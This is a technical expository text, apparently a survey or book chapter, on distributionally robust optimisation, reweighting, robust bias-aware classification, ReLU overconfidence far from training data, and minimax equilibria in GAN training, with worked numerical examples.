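For classification, giving the opponent a separate weight for each example adds almost nothing, though it seems more cautious because it covers shifts that nobody thought to name. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that under the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst reweighted error rises with the ordinary error. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error.

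The proof starts with a classifier whose ordinary error rate is e. The opponent wants as much weight as possible on the mistakes. All mistakes have the same loss, so it can replace their individual weights by the average of those weights without changing the result. Because f is convex, this averaging never increases the divergence. The same holds for the correct answers. The opponent therefore needs only two numbers, a weight r₁ for mistakes and a weight r₀ for correct answers, and it solves

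$$\max\; e\,r_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad e\,r_1+(1-e)\,r_0=1,\qquad e\,f(r_1)+(1-e)\,f(r_0)\le\delta.$$

The worst-case error depends on the classifier only through its error rate, e. Two classifiers with the same e have the same worst-case error, even if one spreads its mistakes evenly and the other makes them all at night.

It remains to show that a higher e gives a higher worst case. Take a second classifier with more mistakes. To bring its reweighted error up to the first classifier's worst case, the opponent can use less extreme weights, because there are more mistakes to share the total. That leaves part of the budget unspent, so the opponent can push the error higher still. (If the second classifier's ordinary error already reaches the first one's worst case, no argument is needed.)

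With the Pearson divergence, the solution is

$$\text{worst-case error}=e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)}$$

until it reaches 1. Treat the losses of models A and B as error rates and set δ to 0.5. Model A's worst-case error is then 0.27 and model B's is 0.35, so this opponent leads to A, the model that fails on 60% of the small group. The bound of 0.27 is valid for every distribution in the set. But ordinary training already minimises it, and the set excludes a deployment made up entirely of the small group.

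The theorem requires the 0-1 loss and an opponent that can weight each example independently. If a classifier's worst-case error is 1, less accurate classifiers have the same worst-case error. The theorem holds for both the true distribution and a finite sample.

Training normally uses a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, for which the equivalence is looser. For common substitutes such as the logistic and cross-entropy losses, Hu and colleagues show that min-max training can still end at the best classifier for the training distribution, given unlimited data and a model class that contains every possible function. For finite data, a restricted class and models with a single numerical output, they show that any stationary point of the worst-case objective is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss puts more emphasis on examples that the model already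 gets badly wrong, including mislabelled ones. The resulting classifier may differ from the ordinary one, but its error under a shift is not reliably lower. In regression, where training and testing use the same loss, the steeper loss can make the model more robust, but it also makes the model sensitive to outliers.

The equivalence fails for named groups because all examples in a group share one weight, so the opponent can't give more weight to a group's mistakes without also giving more to its correct answers. For the Pearson divergence and a small enough δ, Hu and colleagues show that the worst case over groups equals the ordinary error plus √δ times the size-weighted standard deviation of the group errors. With δ = 0.5, the opponent can raise the share of the 5% group to about 20%. Model A's worst-case error is then 0.162 and model B's is 0.126, so the objective now selects B.

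Their experiments with linear classifiers mostly agree. On a letter-recognition dataset with the classes as groups, grouped training cut the worst reweighted error from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. Training that reweighted individual examples cut the worst reweighted error only to 34.7%. On a satellite-image dataset, however, grouped training raised the ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2% and barely changed the worst reweighted error. The evaluation favoured the grouped method because it used the same groups and δ as that method's training.

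### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can fit all its training data. If its loss is zero on every training example, the opponent cannot raise the loss by reweighting the groups. The network is then optimal for both ordinary training and group DRO, even if it still makes errors on new examples from a small group.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three tasks. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The CelebA task is to recognise hair colour in pictures of celebrity faces, few of which show blond men. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

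| Task | Ordinary, long training | Group DRO, long training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

After long training, every model classified at least 99% of its worst training group correctly. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO then brought no improvement in test accuracy on the worst group. That holds for CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO gained 17 points. It did much better when training stopped early, before the networks could fit all the training data. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image tasks, though not on MultiNLI. The fairest comparison is with the best ordinary model, since stopping early made ordinary training far worse on the rare image groups. Against that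 model, group DRO with early stopping gained about 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was between 1 and 4 points lower than that of ordinary long training.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why the weights stop mattering. Their theorems cover both fixed weights and weights that change during training, as in group DRO. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained with the squared loss, each example moves the parameters along its own input, and its weight affects only the size of the move. Suppose that the two training inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with correct answers 3 and 0, and that all parameters start at zero. The parameters then always have the form (a, b, a + b), whatever the weights, and only (2, −1, 1) has that form and fits both answers.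 The weights change the path and speed of training, but if training reaches zero loss, it ends at that same model.

Zhai and colleagues prove similar results for linear classifiers and for very wide networks. They also show that a penalty on the parameters helps only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the training data closely, which agrees with Sagawa's experiments. In a demonstration on six images of digits, ordinary training, fixed group weights and group DRO all produced the same linear model. The theorems assume that the weights settle at positive values, the learning rate is small and training is long. The wide networks in the theory stay close to a linear approximation throughout training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently. They also warn against relying on early stopping, citing large benchmarks where these methods,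 even with early stopping, rarely beat ordinary training.

Two recent papers support the same mechanism. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reviews earlier findings that weighting common losses does not change the final model when it can separate the classes perfectly, and that larger models respond less to weights. It therefore studies retraining only the last layer, which has few enough parameters that the weights still affect the result. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that group DRO can produce a classifier as biased as one trained ordinarily unless regularisation or early stopping prevents overfitting to the small groups.

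Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, study how reweighting affects a network before training ends. They trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Ordinary training separated the common digits from each other by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, the network learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the training labels, and a tenfold imbalance makes the common distinctions about three times as strong as the rare ones. Weighting evens out the learning speeds but doesn't change the end point. This explains why reweighting helps when training stops early, although the experiment used fixed class weights and measured accuracy on the training data.

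The opponent's search is easier here than it was for altered images, because finding the worst of a handful of groups only requires comparing their losses. Fitting the model is harder. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues multiplies each group's weight by exp(νL_g) after every step, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. With ν = 1, two equally weighted groups with losses of 0.05 and 0.60 move to weights of 0.37 and 0.63. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges for convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover neural networks. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one non-convex case, a single neuron, but it comes only within a constant factor of the best worst-case loss.

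### Risk and regret

Group DRO has another weakness that unlimited data would not fix. Its objective treats a group's high loss the same way whether the model fits the group badly or the group's labels are inherently unpredictable.

Suppose that model 1 has a loss of 0.40 on a noisy group and 0.30 on a clean one, while model 2 has losses of 0.41 and 0.02. The best achievable losses are 0.40 on the noisy group and 0.02 on the clean one. Minimising the worst-case loss (minimax risk) selects model 1, because 0.40 is below 0.41, even though its loss is only 0.01 lower on the noisy group and is 0.28 higher on the clean one. Regret is a model's loss on a group minus the best achievable loss on that group. The worst-case regret is 0.28 for model 1 and 0.01 for model 2, so minimax regret selects model 2.

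Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, make the case for regret with a coin. The model picks one number f to predict tosses coded as 0 or 1, and all it knows is that the chance μ of a 1 lies between 1/2 and 1. The expected squared error is

$$(f-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu).$$

The second term is noise that no prediction can remove, and it is largest for the fair coin. Minimax risk sets f to 1/2, the best answer for the fair coin, and its regret reaches 1/4 when the coin always gives 1. Minimax regret sets f to 3/4, which keeps regret to at most 1/16, but its worst expected error is 5/16, compared with 1/4 for minimax risk.

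Minimax regret does not always select a better model than minimax risk, as Agarwal and Zhang show with a second example. Three models have losses of (0, 1.00), (0.50, 0.90) and (0.51, 0.40) on two groups. The best achievable losses are 0 and 0.40, so the worst-case regrets are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.51. Minimax regret selects the second model, which is slightly better than the third on the first group and much worse on the second. Minimax risk selects the third, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. The two criteria differ here because regret on the first group is measured against the first model's zero loss, which no balanced model can approach. If that zero loss is a product of overfitting, minimax regret compares the other models with a loss that is not really achievable.

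Agarwal and Zhang's guarantee assumes losses between 0 and 1 and a known, finite list of possible reweightings. With high probability, their trained model's regret under every listed reweighting is at most the smallest worst-case regret in the model class plus a sampling term. The main part of that term is √(σ²/n) times a factor for the complexity of the models and the list, where n is the number of training examples and σ² is the largest average squared weight. If deployment might consist entirely of a group that makes up 5% of the training data, that group's weight is 20 and σ² is 0.05 × 20² = 20. With 10,000 training examples, the square root is 0.045, the same as 1/√500, so the precision depends on the 500 examples from the small group. Minimax risk has a similar guarantee, but it bounds every group's loss by the worst group's. In the example with the noisy group, the bound on the clean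 group's loss would be at least 0.40, although a loss of 0.02 is possible.

Using regret requires an estimate of the best achievable loss for each reweighting, which Agarwal and Zhang get by fitting a separate model to each one. Regret does not help when the network fits all its training data, because the estimated best loss and the network's estimated regret are then both zero for every group.

*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) proves that, across all mixtures of the known groups, a model's regret, like its risk, is highest on a single group. Regret is the model's loss minus the best achievable loss. The best achievable loss on a mixture is at least the weighted average of the best achievable losses on its groups, because the same model has to be used on all of them. The model's regret on the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average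 of its regrets on the groups. In a 50:50 mixture of the noisy and clean groups, model 1 has a loss of 0.35, and no model can do better than 0.21. Model 1's regret on the mixture is therefore at most 0.14, compared with 0.28 on the clean group alone.

They also extend the guarantee beyond mixtures, for regression with squared error. Suppose the correct answer averages x at one site and 3x at another, and the inputs have the same distribution everywhere. A third site where it averages 2x need not be a mixture of those two, since a mixture would contain answers scattered around both lines. A model's regret at the third site still cannot exceed the larger of its regrets at the first two, provided the model class includes all weighted averages of the two lines. This holds because regret here is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the site's true average, and squared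 distance is convex. The corresponding bound on risk needs an extra assumption, such as equal noise at every site, because a noisier site would raise the loss of any model. Both bounds allow a new relation between inputs and answers but require the input distribution to stay the same, so they do not apply to a camera site with new vegetation.

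## Theorems on confidence away from the training data

It is hard to guarantee a low error rate at a camera site with new vegetation. A more modest aim is for the model's confidence to fall on photographs from that site. One min-max method provably achieves this if it is given the likelihood of each input under the training distribution. But a theorem shows that the confidence of networks built from rectified linear units approaches certainty far from the training data, regardless of how they are trained.

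### An opponent that chooses the labels

In the theorems so far, the opponent changed the inputs or their proportions. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, let it change the labels instead. They take the deployment inputs as given, for example from a large collection of unlabelled photographs. The opponent picks a label distribution Q(y|x), which is the probability of each answer y for each input x. Its choice must reproduce certain averages from the labelled training data, such as the share of photographs that show deer. If Φ(x, y) lists the quantities to average and c contains their training averages, the game is

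$$\min_{\hat P}\;\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{trg}},\,y\sim Q(\cdot|x)}\big[-\log\hat P(y|x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{src}},\,y\sim Q(\cdot|x)}\big[\Phi(x,y)\big]=c.$$

P_src is the distribution of training inputs (the source) and P_trg the distribution of deployment inputs (the target). The loss is the log loss (cross-entropy). The opponent has to match averages computed over source inputs, while the loss is computed over target inputs. Where source inputs are rare and target inputs are common, the opponent can therefore change labels with little effect on those averages and a large effect on the loss.

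If the opponent's choice, Q, were known, the best forecast would be Q itself, and its expected loss would be the entropy of Q, the average of −log Q(y|x) under Q. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that under general conditions the minimum and maximum can be swapped without changing the game's value, so the forecast with the smallest worst-case log loss is the permitted distribution with the highest entropy. They credit this link to earlier work by Topsøe and extend it to other losses. They decline to recommend minimax as a principle of inference and note that it has its own problems.

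The remaining task is to maximise entropy on the target inputs while matching averages on the source inputs. With a multiplier θ for the averages and a multiplier λ(x) to make the probabilities at each x sum to 1, setting the derivative with respect to Q(y|x) to zero gives

$$-P_{\text{trg}}(x)\big(\log Q(y|x)+1\big)+P_{\text{src}}(x)\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x,y)+\lambda(x)=0.$$

Dividing by P_trg(x) and collecting the terms that do not depend on y leaves

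$$\hat P(y|x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{P_{\text{src}}(x)}{P_{\text{trg}}(x)}\;\theta\cdot\Phi(x,y)\right).$$

Liu and Ziebart call this the robust bias-aware classifier. It is an ordinary logistic classifier whose scores θ·Φ are multiplied by the density ratio P_src/P_trg. For two classes whose scores differ by 4, the confidence is 0.98 at a density ratio of 1, 0.88 at 0.5, 0.60 at 0.1 and 0.50 at 0. Where the source density is zero, every class has the same probability. Where the ratio exceeds 1, confidence is higher than under the ordinary formula, but deployment inputs are less common there than training inputs.

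Fitting θ requires no target labels. The gradient of the objective is the difference between the training averages and the averages that the model's forecasts produce on the training inputs. The problem is convex, so gradient ascent reaches the global optimum.

### Why the loss equals the entropy

Write Z(x) for the sum that makes the probabilities at x add up to 1. For any label distribution Q that matches the averages exactly, the model's log loss on the target is

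$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{trg}}}\big[\log Z(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{trg}},Q}\!\left[\frac{P_{\text{src}}(x)}{P_{\text{trg}}(x)}\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{trg}}}\big[\log Z(x)\big]-\theta\cdot c.$$

The density ratio turns an average over target inputs into an average over source inputs, which the constraint fixes at c. This requires the target to give some probability to every input that the source does. The right-hand side does not depend on Q, so the loss is the same for every true distribution that matches the averages. The model's own forecast is one of these distributions, and its log loss against itself is its entropy, so the target log loss equals that entropy. An engineer can compute it from unlabelled photographs. Grünwald and Dawid call a forecast with this property an equalizer rule.

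In the wildlife survey, suppose the training photographs are 90% day and 10% night, the new survey is 40% day and 60% night, and every animal is a deer or a fox. The engineer records only that 80% of the training photographs show deer. The density ratios are 2.25 by day and 0.17 by night, and the robust forecast that matches the recorded statistic gives deer a probability of 83% by day and 53% by night. A logistic classifier that matches the same statistic gives 80% for both. The table shows the log loss on the new survey, in nats, under two possible truths that both produce 80% deer in the training data.

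| True share of deer | Logistic forecast | Robust forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 80% by day, 80% by night | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 85% by day, 35% by night | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The entropy of the robust forecast is also 0.60, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50% everywhere. The logistic classifier does better if the day pattern holds at night and much worse if it does not.

Because c is estimated from a finite sample, Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart (2015), in *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction*, let the opponent miss the averages by up to δ, which is equivalent to penalizing the size of θ. The forecast's entropy is then an upper bound on its loss. If δ is large enough to cover the sampling error with probability 1 − α, the bound holds with at least that probability. In the example, with a margin of 3 percentage points either way, the highest-entropy forecast matches a deer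 share of 77%, the permitted value closest to an even split. Its entropy is 0.617. Its loss is 0.599 if the true share is 80%, and would equal the entropy only if the true share were 77%.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only under strict covariate shift, where the relation between input and label is the same at the old and new sites. If a silhouette that was usually a deer at the old sites is usually a goat at the new one, the true label distribution at the new site may not match the old averages, and the bound fails.

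The guarantee also needs the correct density ratio. Liu and Ziebart treat density estimation as a separate problem, but errors in the estimates undermine the guarantee. Suppose that 90% of the new survey's photographs were taken at night, instead of the expected 60%. If the true deer shares are 85% by day and 35% by night, the loss is then 0.68, above the guaranteed bound of 0.60. Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart point out that the forecasts become needlessly uncertain if the estimated density of the labelled data is too narrow, and that the bound is unlikely to hold if it is too broad. Density estimation is especially hard for images. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, replace it with a second network that learns to distinguish source images from target images, and train both networks together. They report better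 calibration in their experiments, but acknowledge that the learned weights lose their original properties as density ratios, so the proof no longer covers them.

Finally, the true label distribution must lie in the opponent's set. Using fewer statistics makes this easier to satisfy but leaves the opponent more freedom. If the engineer had recorded the deer share separately for day and night, the opponent would have had no choice left and the model would have forecast the true shares. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) shows the effect on artificial data in two dimensions. Moving from first-order statistics to statistics up to third order cut the entropy from 0.93 to 0.73 and the loss from 0.74 to 0.53.

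Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee may be very weak. If the new site shares no inputs with the old ones, the density ratio is zero for every new photograph, and the classifier gives every species equal probability. Its log loss is log K for K species, the same as for an untrained model. Liu and Ziebart (2017) warn in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* that with high-dimensional inputs, the forecasts can become nearly uniform wherever training support is lacking.

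The usual alternative, importance weighting, multiplies each training example's loss by P_trg/P_src. This minimises the target loss given unlimited data, provided every target input has some source density, but a few examples with huge weights can dominate when data is limited. Liu and Ziebart (2014) prove that importance weighting is the special case of their game in which the reweighted training averages must hold on the target itself, which is a strong assumption about how far the statistics generalise. They therefore proposed intermediate versions in 2017. In an artificial example with noisy labels, the test loss fell as the assumption grew stronger, then rose at full importance weighting.

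The 2014 paper compares the methods on four public datasets with artificially biased training samples. The robust classifier's average log loss was significantly better than that of a uniform forecast on all four. Logistic regression and importance weighting were significantly worse than uniform on three, but predicted better on the fourth, where their assumptions held. In Liu, Fathony and Ziebart's results on a four-class vehicle dataset with linear features, the robust method had a log loss of 1.94 bits, compared with 2 for a uniform forecast, 4.94 for importance weighting and 8.15 for logistic regression. The robust method and logistic regression were both right 36% of the time, so the robust method's far lower loss came from being less confident when wrong.

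### Low confidence and calibration

A uniform forecast is calibrated only if the classes happen to be equally common. Suppose 90% of the animals at the new site are deer and the model, having no evidence, gives deer and fox 50% each. Its forecast for deer is 40 percentage points too low, and its log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a forecast of 90%. The uniform forecast avoids confident mistakes, but a ranger who checks every photograph with confidence below 0.6 would have to check them all.

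The entropy guarantee does not ensure calibration. Any fully calibrated model has an average log loss equal to its average entropy, because the outcomes at each forecast occur with the forecast probabilities. But a model can have equal loss and entropy without being calibrated. In the survey example, the robust classifier's loss equals its entropy whichever row of the table is true, but its forecast of 53% deer by night is too low if the true share is 80% and too high if it is 35%. Its expected calibration error is 0.17 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart describe their model's uncertainty as closely calibrated to its loss, but this refers to the average over all target inputs, not to each level of confidence.

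A nearly uniform forecast can still be overconfident. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart report 10% accuracy for the linear robust classifier on a seven-class satellite dataset. With seven classes, the most likely class always has a predicted probability of at least 1/7, or about 14%, so the classifier's confidence exceeded its accuracy.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the exact condition for calibration to persist under covariate shift. Calibration at a particular forecast carries over from source to target if and only if the average true probability of each class, taken over all inputs that receive that forecast, is the same in both. For example, suppose a model assigns "deer" a confidence of 0.8 on some day photographs, where it is right 90% of the time, and on some night photographs, where it is right 60% of the time. With two day photographs for every night one,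 it is right 80% of the time and therefore calibrated. With the proportions reversed, it is right 70% of the time and no longer calibrated. If it were right 80% of the time in both conditions, changing the proportions would not affect calibration. Covariate shift therefore need not harm calibration, but checking the condition requires true class probabilities on the target. Dong and colleagues estimate these with an extra output layer that learns from source labels, and such estimates are least trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs.

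Learning theory also uses "calibrated" to describe loss functions, not just forecasts. A surrogate loss (a smooth or convex substitute for the 0-1 loss) is calibrated if minimizing it also minimizes the 0-1 loss. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has this property, but its optimal score is the same whether the more likely of two classes has a probability of 51% or 99%, so the score cannot serve as a confidence. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart prove a related result for a version of the robust classifier with a very flexible set of features. As the data grow, its error rate on the target approaches the lowest possible. The proof assumes an exact density ratio and positive source density everywhere, so it does not cover inputs that the source never produces.

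### Certainty far from the data

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that along almost every ray from the origin, a ReLU network's confidence in some class tends to 1.

The proof rests on geometry. Once we fix which units are active, the network computes a linear function of its input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within region l its class scores are

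$$f(x)=V^{l}x+a^{l},$$

with one row of the matrix V^l for each class. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the scores of classes k and j is

$$\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)\cdot x+(a_k-a_j),$$

where v_k and v_j are rows of V^l. The class whose row has the largest product with x pulls ahead of every other class at a constant rate, and the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends exponentially on the gap. If the gap between two classes is 0.5α − 1, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 4, 0.98 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 20.

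The theorem requires that no region's matrix V^l contain two identical rows. If the two leading classes had identical rows, the gap between their outputs would stay constant and the network's confidence could not approach 1. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network whose output is not constant, and a violation would affect only points in that region. "Almost every" excludes directions in which two different rows give exactly the same value.

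The condition depends only on the final weights, not on how they were found. Adversarial training on small perturbations uses only points within ε of the training examples, so its objective does not directly constrain the slopes in the outermost regions, though it may reduce them indirectly. If the gap grew as 0.25α − 1 instead of 0.5α − 1, the network would still reach a confidence of 0.98, but at α = 20 instead of α = 10.

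Training against a Wasserstein adversary with a squared-distance penalty also fails to control confidence far from the training data, even though it sets no fixed limit on how far the adversary can move an input. The log loss of a ReLU network rises by at most some constant L per unit of distance, while the penalty for a move of length r is γr². Any move longer than L/γ therefore adds more penalty than loss. With L = 2 and γ = 3, the adversary never moves an input by more than 0.67, so training never tests the model's confidence farther than that from the training data.

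Adjusting the outputs after training with temperature scaling also fails, because dividing every score by a constant slows the growth of the gap between scores without stopping it. Combining several networks does not help in general. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that a range of other uncertainty measures, including some computed from several ReLU classifiers, also settle at fixed values far from the data. Hein and colleagues designed adversarial confidence enhanced training to lower confidence on noise images, but networks trained this way still reached 99.9% confidence when the noise was scaled up enough.

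The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate its scope. A network with smooth units or attention layers, such as a typical language model, does not divide its input space into finitely many linear pieces, so it needs a separate argument.

### Bounded inputs and networks that avoid the problem

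The theorem describes what happens as an input is scaled up without limit, but many inputs are bounded. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image whose brightest pixel is 0.8 can be scaled by at most 1.25 and remain valid. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. They also scaled up random noise until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then moved the scaled noise back into the valid range. Even within that range, the digit network gave 98.7% of these images a confidence above 95%, and the CIFAR-10 network did so for 99.9%.

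Some inputs grow steadily in ordinary use, such as the time since a patient's last scan. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) reports that predictions can reach their limiting behaviour just a few years beyond the observed time points.

Radial-basis networks behave in the opposite way. Each class score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the N training examples,

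$$f_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_{ki}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2},$$

where γ now sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from every example, all the bumps are close to zero, so all the scores are too. Hein and colleagues prove that each of K classes receives a probability within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

$$r^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}\right),$$

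where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 beyond a distance of 2.64. This guarantees low confidence, not calibration, and Hein and colleagues leave open whether a class of neural networks has a similar guarantee.

The robust bias-aware formula can also avoid high confidence far from the data, because multiplying the scores by a density ratio makes them non-linear. Suppose the gap between two classes' scores is 0.5α and the density ratio falls as e^(−α). At α = 10 the product is 0.0002 and the confidence is 0.50. This result depends on the ratio being right far from the data, where it is hardest to estimate. If the ratio comes from a ReLU network that separates source images from target images, the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to that network too, so its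 confidence in one answer approaches 1 along almost every ray. If that answer is "target", the estimated ratio goes to zero and the classifier's confidence falls, as intended. If it is "source", the ratio grows without limit, and the correction makes the classifier more confident on inputs that neither dataset contains.

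## Theorems on the equilibrium between two learners

In a game between two learned models, the opponent is a network that keeps learning from batch to batch, rather than a search that restarts for each batch. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), for example, a generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. Discriminator updates raise the objective, and generator updates lower it.

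When the opponent is learned, the uncertainty set is whatever its network can produce. The inner maximisation is not completed, because the opponent usually takes only a few steps before the first model changes again. The theory therefore concerns where the two learners might reach an equilibrium and what that equilibrium would guarantee.

### Saddle points and the minimax theorem

Let x be the model's parameters, y the opponent's parameters (not an input and its label, as before), and f(x, y) the loss. A saddle point is a pair (x*, y*) such that, for every x and y,

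$$f(x^*,y)\;\le\;f(x^*,y^*)\;\le\;f(x,y^*).$$

The left-hand inequality is the guarantee that the loss of x* never exceeds f(x*, y*), whatever the opponent does. The right-hand inequality means that no other x does better against y*. When one player's loss is the other's gain, a saddle point is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

If the model commits first, it can hold the loss to min max f, the lowest worst-case loss. If the opponent commits first, it can force a loss of max min f. Because moving second is an advantage, max min f is never larger than min max f, and the two are equal when f has a saddle point. Von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) guarantees a saddle point when f is continuous, both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets, and f is convex in x for every y and concave in y for every x. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and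 Zampetakis, 2020) states that gradient-based methods efficiently find an approximate saddle point for smooth losses that meet these conditions.

Neural networks fail the convexity condition. The value of a convex function halfway between two points is at most the average of its values at those points. One counterexample is a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and is trained to return 1 for the input 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but the weights halfway between them, (0, 0), give an output of 0 and a squared error of 1. An opponent's network fails the concavity condition for similar reasons.

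Randomising restores both conditions. If each player picks a probability distribution over its options (a mixed strategy), the average loss is linear in each distribution. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in fixed moves, but it has one when both players choose each move a third of the time. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) point out in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that such an equilibrium for GANs may involve an infinite mixture of networks, which makes little sense in practice. Training normally produces one network per player.

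### Games without an equilibrium

Daskalakis and colleagues give a simple game with no saddle point. The model chooses x and the opponent chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and the model's loss is (x − y)². Whenever the numbers differ, the model can lower the loss by matching y, and whenever they are equal, the opponent can raise it by moving away. If the model commits first, its best choice is 1/2, with a worst-case loss of 1/4. If the opponent commits first, the model matches it and the loss is 0. The opponent can guarantee an average loss of 1/4 only by randomising, which it does by tossing a coin to choose between 0 and 1.

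Even a local equilibrium, from which neither player gains by a small change, may not exist. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan prove this for fixed strategies in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019), using the function sin(x + y). Since x and y enter the function in the same way, any point that is a minimum in x for the model is also a minimum in y, where the opponent needs a maximum. They also argue that a Nash equilibrium is the wrong target, because in adversarial training and GANs one player commits first. A global minimax point pairs the model's best first move with the opponent's best reply. It gives the lowest possible worst-case loss, and it exists whenever the loss f is continuous and both players' sets of options are closed and bounded.

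Gradient training need not stay at such a point. One example is f = 0.2xy − cos y, with y between −2π and 2π. The model's best choice is x = 0, and y = π and y = −π are equally good replies to it. At either reply, the gradient with respect to x is not zero, so the next step moves the model away from x = 0.

A GAN whose generator can reproduce the data has an equilibrium, in which the generator does so and the discriminator's output is constant. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that a GAN may have none otherwise. In their theorem, the data follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, greater than 1, in every direction, and the generator is a linear function that cannot stretch its standard normal noise. The result covers the original GAN and many related GANs if the discriminator is unrestricted and the noise has as many dimensions as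 the data. It also covers a GAN based on squared Wasserstein distance and, in one dimension, the standard Wasserstein GAN.

In one dimension, the discriminator D may change its output by at most 1 per unit of distance, and it maximises its average output on the data minus its average output on the generated numbers. Let σ be 2. The generator comes closest to the data with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0. The best discriminator against this generator is D(x) = |x|, because the data lie further from 0, and it gives an objective of 0.80. But the generator can then lower the objective to 0.43 by adding 1 to all its outputs. The shifted numbers fit the data worse, and a retrained discriminator would detect the shift, so no generator and discriminator are best replies to each other.

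Farnia and Ozdaglar also show that an equilibrium does exist for both Wasserstein versions if σ is below 1 and the generator cannot shrink its noise. A mismatch between generator and data therefore does not always rule out an equilibrium.

They also trained three standard GAN designs on handwritten digits and celebrity faces. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. If training had reached an equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered the objective any further. In all six runs, the objective fell quickly and the images lost their quality completely, so the good images had depended on the discriminator continuing to train.

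### How hard an equilibrium is to find

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game has even an approximate saddle point is NP-hard, so they study a local version. At an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium, neither player can improve by ε or more with a move of at most δ. If the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most L, such points always exist for δ below √(2ε/L). With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, this permits moves of up to about 0.14. This guarantee is weaker than a saddle point's because it limits the loss only against small changes to the opponent's parameters. A very different opponent could do much more damage.

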